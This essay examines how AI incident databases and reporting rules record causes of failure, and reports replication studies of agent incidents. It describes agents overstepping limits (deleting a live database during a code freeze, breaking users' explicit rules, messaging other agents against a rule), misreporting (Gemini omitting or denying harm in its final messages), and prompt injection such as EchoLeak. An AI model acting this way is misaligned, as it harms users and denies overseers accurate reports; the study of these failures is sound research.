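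## What incident databases and reporting rules record as causes

Companies seldom publish logs and replays as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, so most research on why AI systems fail relies on public databases of incidents. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, one of the largest, and editors review it before adding it. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and the evidence they keep consists of published articles, nearly all from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories automatically and groups those about the same event.

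These methods find failures but don't measure how often the systems were used. A journalist who writes about an agent that deleted a company's database has no reason to count the agents that did the same job safely. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, add that the press favours surprising or controversial cases, and that a handful of people have submitted hundreds of articles each to the AI Incident Database. One of these contributors described stopping the search for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when time ran out. The number of recorded incidents of a given kind is therefore a poor guide to how often that kind of failure happens.

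Even the date when the harm began is often missing. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the two databases with a third and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. For 865 of the 1,901 they studied most closely, they had no start date and used the database entry date instead. An analyst cannot reliably tell whether such an incident came before or after a software update.

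The editors hoped that companies would fill these gaps, and in 2023 they began tagging official responses. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. Only 48 had an article tagged as a response, and 97% of the tagged articles did not meet the editors' definition. Many contained reactions from victims or lawmakers, and others quoted companies blaming someone else. One developer, whose sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, said that its customers could adjust the model. In the few official statements, companies promised improvement without explaining what they had learned.

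Organisations were no more likely to respond to an incident when it was clear who was responsible. A single known organisation had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those that received a response. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations get better answers than individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation. If this pattern is general, the public record of causes is most complete for incidents that harmed influential victims.

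### Goals, methods and failure causes

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a way to infer technical causes from such limited evidence. An annotator labels the system's goal, the method it used and the technical failure that led to the harm. According to the AI Incident Database's page on this taxonomy, called *GMF* after goals, methods and failures, annotators mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they think it only probable, and they attach the passages and reasoning that support it.

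Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the scheme with incident 72. In 2017, Facebook's translation software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The goal, translation, is clear from the press reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with translation systems and asks experts how engineers usually build them. This might suggest a method such as a transformer, a common type of neural network, which the annotator would label "potential" unless Facebook had confirmed it. The annotator then infers a cause from the goal, the method and the earlier incidents. One candidate would be distributional bias, for instance if the training data contained little of the dialect the man wrote in.

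This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but it doesn't test one, because the annotator has not seen the training data or run the greeting through the software again. The method also turns past guesses into evidence for new ones. If annotators blamed distributional bias for the first few translation incidents, the next annotator will find a record that seems to support the same answer.

By November 2022, Pittaras and McGregor had labelled 41 incidents, with an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes each. About 49% of all the labels were "known". Goals and methods also made up 49% of the labels, so the known labels could all be goals and methods, which would make every failure cause a guess. Some causes were probably known, but the published figures do not show how many.

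### No value for chance

None of the schemes covered here has a category for bad luck. Pittaras and McGregor define failure causes as systemic technical failures, which excludes a rare unlucky output, although annotators can add new labels. The AI Incident Database also uses labels from an MIT scheme that names one main cause of each risk. The main cause is AI in 699 incidents, a human in 281 and something else in eight. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorts 499 incidents by 14 failure modes, none of which is chance. The most common is malicious use, with 198 incidents, and 56 involve hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact.

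Suppose 20 of 100 incidents were bad luck, meaning that the systems' makers had estimated the failure rate correctly and a rare failure happened anyway. Coders who have to choose a technical cause will assign those 20 to causes such as hallucination or biased data. The statistics will then include no incidents of bad luck and too many for each of the other causes. They are no evidence that bad luck is rare, because the count would be zero however common it was.

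Adding "chance" to the list of causes would not solve the problem, because a failure can be both a technical fault and bad luck. Even a one-in-a-million hallucination is a hallucination. It is bad luck if a correct risk model had allowed for it, and no press report contains the information needed to check that. Companies would also have a reason to prefer the new label, as banks did when supervisors accepted bad luck as an excuse. It would be more useful to keep the technical cause and add separate fields for the failure rate the company had claimed, the exposure and the result of any replay. Most of these fields would be empty at first, but readers could see what was missing.

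Engineers inside a company can fill such fields. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs language models for customers. From the service's logs, they could calculate that timeouts fell from 2.72% of one customer's requests in February 2025 to 0.47% in March, after engineers changed the way they handled long requests. Yet even their scheme has no category for chance. It assigned one of four root causes to every incident, including the 75 in which staff took no action or only watched, typically because the problem was temporary or fixed itself.

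### What agreement between coders measures

Ranganathan and colleagues attributed 60% of the incidents to the software that runs the models, 20% to infrastructure, 16% to configuration and 4% to operations. To check the labels, they relabelled a random sample of 31 incidents and calculated *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

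Kappa is 1 if the labels always match and 0 if they match only as often as random labels would. If the sample had the same mix of causes as the full set, random labels in those proportions would match 43% of the time (0.60² + 0.20² + 0.16² + 0.04²). Matching on 29 of the 31 incidents, or 94%, would then give the reported kappa of (0.94 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.89. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00.

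A high kappa shows that people apply a rule consistently, not that the rule finds the real cause. When an incident had several causes, the coders at Microsoft recorded whichever one the written summary mentioned first. About 40% of the failures blamed on the model-running software were timeouts, but too few chips can cause a timeout, and the same scheme counts a chip shortage as an infrastructure problem. If the summary mentions the timeout first, both coders will probably blame the software, even if the real cause was a chip shortage.

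Coders who rely on the same source can agree on a cause and all be wrong. One headline reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. Coders who read only the headline would all have blamed the agent.

Coders can also agree because they resemble each other. Allmendinger and colleagues used two versions of Claude, whose labels for the type of risk agreed with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. Two models from one company may misread an article in the same way, so the agreement between one of them and a human coder on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92, matters more. The study coded the kind of harm, such as discrimination or a security vulnerability, and not what produced it, so neither result validates judgments about causes.

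Li and colleagues had two people code the incidents and discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. This catches careless errors but can't supply missing facts. When an article did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders imagined the worst case and coded that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the available information is often not enough to infer that a failure caused the harm.

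### What investigators would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on methods from industries such as aviation to set out what an investigation should look for. It groups possible causes into *system factors*, such as training data and the system prompt; *contextual factors*, such as an unclear task or a malicious webpage; and *cognitive errors*, in which an agent overlooks information, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice incorrectly. An incident usually involves all three, because flaws in the system and its surroundings lead to the error that immediately precedes the harm.

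They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The surrounding software's failure to filter the email was a system factor, and the email itself was a contextual factor. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have misclassified the instructions as the user's, or it may have correctly classified them as foreign and followed them anyway. Clearer marking of outside text might address the first error, and different training the second, but the public record does not show which one occurred.

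To settle such questions, investigators need three kinds of information.

- Activity logs, with every input and output, the agent's written reasoning and the time of each step.
- Documentation of the system and access to it, including the exact version, the random seed and a record of recent changes.
- Details of the agent's tools, such as their permissions, their errors and what they returned.

Databases that depend on press reports have almost none of this information, and companies may no longer have it by the time the press reports an incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing.

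With the logs and system access, investigators could replay an incident, as Anthropic and UK AISI did with Claude's break-ins, and estimate how often the system fails in the same situation. But the list does not include the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Without that number, investigators could explain one failure in detail and still not know how soon to expect another.

### Rebuilding reported incidents

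Replaying an incident requires a transcript, which outsiders seldom have. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, instead rebuilt incidents from public reports to test whether the cause named in each report produces the harm. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find reports, check them against more detailed sources and write an offline simulation of each incident. Other models then attempt the same task in the simulation.

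The agents collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The check corrected 76 of these records, usually a number, a date or the name of a model, and found two that conflicted with their sources, including the Swedish television story. Another seven remained unconfirmed. Wang and colleagues kept the 199 incidents in which the agent's own decision caused the harm and which could be reproduced without training a model. They sorted these into 38 classes by setting and root cause, picked the best-documented one or two from each class, and added others. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents.

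Two models from different companies chose the root causes, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two differed on at least one label for 134 of the 253 incidents, though kappa across the six kinds of label ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. When the third model labelled 72 incidents again without access to the earlier answers, it chose the same root cause for 55. One of the researchers agreed with the final labels on all 30 incidents in another sample, perhaps because accepting a label is easier than arriving at it independently.

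The catalogue also shows how much a count of causes depends on who reports the incidents. The most common root cause, in 82 of the 199 incidents, was an untrusted instruction, meaning that an agent obeyed text planted in something like a webpage or an email. But most of those 82 were demonstrations by security researchers. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone in the real world, only two had this cause, and 62 involved no attacker.

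Wang and colleagues think the number of incidents per company mostly follows the size and openness of the company's user base. Anthropic's products were involved in 53 incidents, OpenAI's in 50 and Google's in 22. Monthly incidents rose by a factor of about 2.6 between 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. The rate per use roughly halved if people used agents five times as much in 2026, but it rose if use only doubled.

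Wang and colleagues use an incident at Replit, which makes a coding agent, to explain their method. In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's live database during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. In the replication, an agent has to fix a bug in a program whose tests wipe the live database. In a matched control, the agent has the same task, but the tests use a temporary database. The effect of the hazard is

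P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

Ordinary code, rather than another model, checks whether the records survived. Across five current models, agents wiped the database in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. The two sets of sessions differ only in the suspected cause, so this comparison is much better evidence than a label.

The average rate was one half, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna never wiped the database in 66 sessions, which puts its rate below about 5% by the rule of three. The incident may therefore have been typical of one model and very unlikely for another, but few public reports name the model involved.

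Each model attempted every replication at least three times. The table gives the share of sessions with the hazard present that ended in harm.

| Cause | Replications | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered tool | 13 | 49% | 62% | 73% | 62% | 67% |
| Major action without a check | 19 | 32% | 29% | 43% | 44% | 43% |
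| Left the scope of the task | 9 | 21% | 27% | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Wrong file, account or amount | 10 | 21% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Obeyed planted text | 43 | 7% | 0% | 9% | 22% | 28% |
| Broke the user's explicit rule | 8 | 0% | 23% | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| All replications | 108 | 18% | 19% | 25% | 31% | 33% |

With the hazard removed, no model caused harm in more than about 1% of sessions overall. Most of the variation in harm came from differences between incidents, not between models. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. A sixth, newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same 63 replications. It could not be compared on the other 45, mainly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

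Wang and colleagues reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 replications, but the five current models did so in only 57, or 53%. The evidence was statistically significant for 32. The researchers tried older and weaker models on the other 51, which reproduced 23. They then changed some of the simulations, for example by giving agents more turns or restoring a missing feature of the product, and reproduced another 16. These changes were reasonable, and the researchers also applied them to the controls, but anyone who keeps adjusting only the failures will end up with a high success rate. The 89% is best read as the share of incidents that the researchers could get at least one model to reproduce.

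### Whether the repeated failures were chance

To see how stable the results were, Wang and colleagues ran 15 of the replications at least 30 more times with GPT-5.6 Luna. The model never caused harm in five of them, always did in four, and did in between 40% and 93% of sessions in the other six. None of the 15 had a rate between zero and 40%, as would be expected if the harm were an occasional slip. The researchers chose these 15 because they discuss them by name, so the pattern may not hold for all 108 replications, but it looks much more like a persistent tendency in the model than a series of rare chance events.

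The study also replayed 208 harmful sessions from just before the first harmful step, letting the same model choose that step five more times. It classed a failure as a "rare slip" if the model repeated it fewer than three times in five and then not at all in three further attempts. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a category for chance, and it applied to only 14 sessions, or 7%. Even this figure overstates the role of chance, because a model that takes the harmful step 20% of the time would meet the definition in nearly half of such tests, and a 20% failure rate is not rare by any reasonable standard of risk.

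For 118 of the 208 sessions, changing one thing in the transcript at least halved the harm. The most common reasons were that the task had asked for the harmful step or that the model had not seen the hazard. In another 42 sessions, the model took the harmful step in at least four of five repeats, and no change, including a warning about the hazard, made enough difference. Another 34 sessions, about one in six, fit none of the categories and were left unexplained, but this record is still more informative than a database that gives every incident a cause.

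ROGUE-AI measures how often an agent fails when the hazard is present, because every incident session contains the hazard. The low share of rare slips therefore doesn't mean that these incidents are common in practice. If few coding sessions have tests that wipe a live database, a company could have correctly estimated a low overall rate of deletions. The first deletion would then be bad luck for the company, even though the agent fails readily whenever the hazard is present.

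### Limits of the replications

The simulations are another source of uncertainty. As a check, a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original versions. Harm occurred at similar rates, in 11 of 30 sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the originals, but the two versions agreed on whether the harm recurred for only six of the 11 incidents. The average over many replications may therefore be fairly reliable, while the result for any one incident depends heavily on which model built the simulation.

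A failed replication is not evidence that the original report was false. No model reproduced EchoLeak, though the flaw was real and Microsoft fixed it. For most of the 12 incidents that nobody could reproduce, the reports lacked details of the conversation or the tool results before the harmful step. Some reports also rely on the agent's own account, which is often wrong. Gemini's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

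OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was too complex to recreate in full, so Wang and colleagues tested only how the agents began to cooperate. They gave 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents separate tasks and withheld a necessary key from 35 of them. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 asked for their keys there. When it listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted. The researchers calculated a probability of about three in 10,000 that such a difference would occur by chance, but they treated the agents as independent when all 35 without a key read one another's posts. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other agents.

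### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, would have companies describe the chain of events and provide "a root cause analysis" covering, as far as possible, the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. The quoted wording does not require a failure rate or the number of comparable runs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had also not explained how to do the analysis or what information to base it on. A company could therefore give a complete and honest account of one failure without helping the regulator judge whether such failures are rare.

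In the United States, Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The rule covers material AI risks but does not require companies to report an incident's root cause or a failure rate. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that companies made before and after them. For half of the incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Disclosures covered 67% of system failures, which can hurt the company directly, and 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information.

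Only about 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its disclosure to refer to what had happened. One reason may be that the disclosures were too vague to be wrong. A company can satisfy the rule by warning investors that its AI "may" make errors. That warning gives no probability, so it contains no risk model that anyone could test against the number of errors that occur.

American vehicle recall reports come a little closer to giving a failure rate. The form has a field for the share of vehicles with the defect, and another for the cause, which Waymo left blank. But a defect in every car may cause a failure every day or once in ten years, so the share of vehicles is not a failure rate either.

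Aviation has a fuller system. Airlines and manufacturers must report accidents, and specialists from an independent body such as the NTSB investigate them and publish detailed findings. Authorities also record how many flights and hours aircraft fly, so analysts can calculate accident rates. The founder of the AI Incident Database took aviation as the model but had no investigators. Most AI incidents therefore have no public investigation reports. The Uber crash in Tempe was an exception because it was a transport accident, which gave the NTSB the power to examine the car's recordings. Richards and colleagues cite a later study that used the public reports on that crash to identify 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the company's culture.
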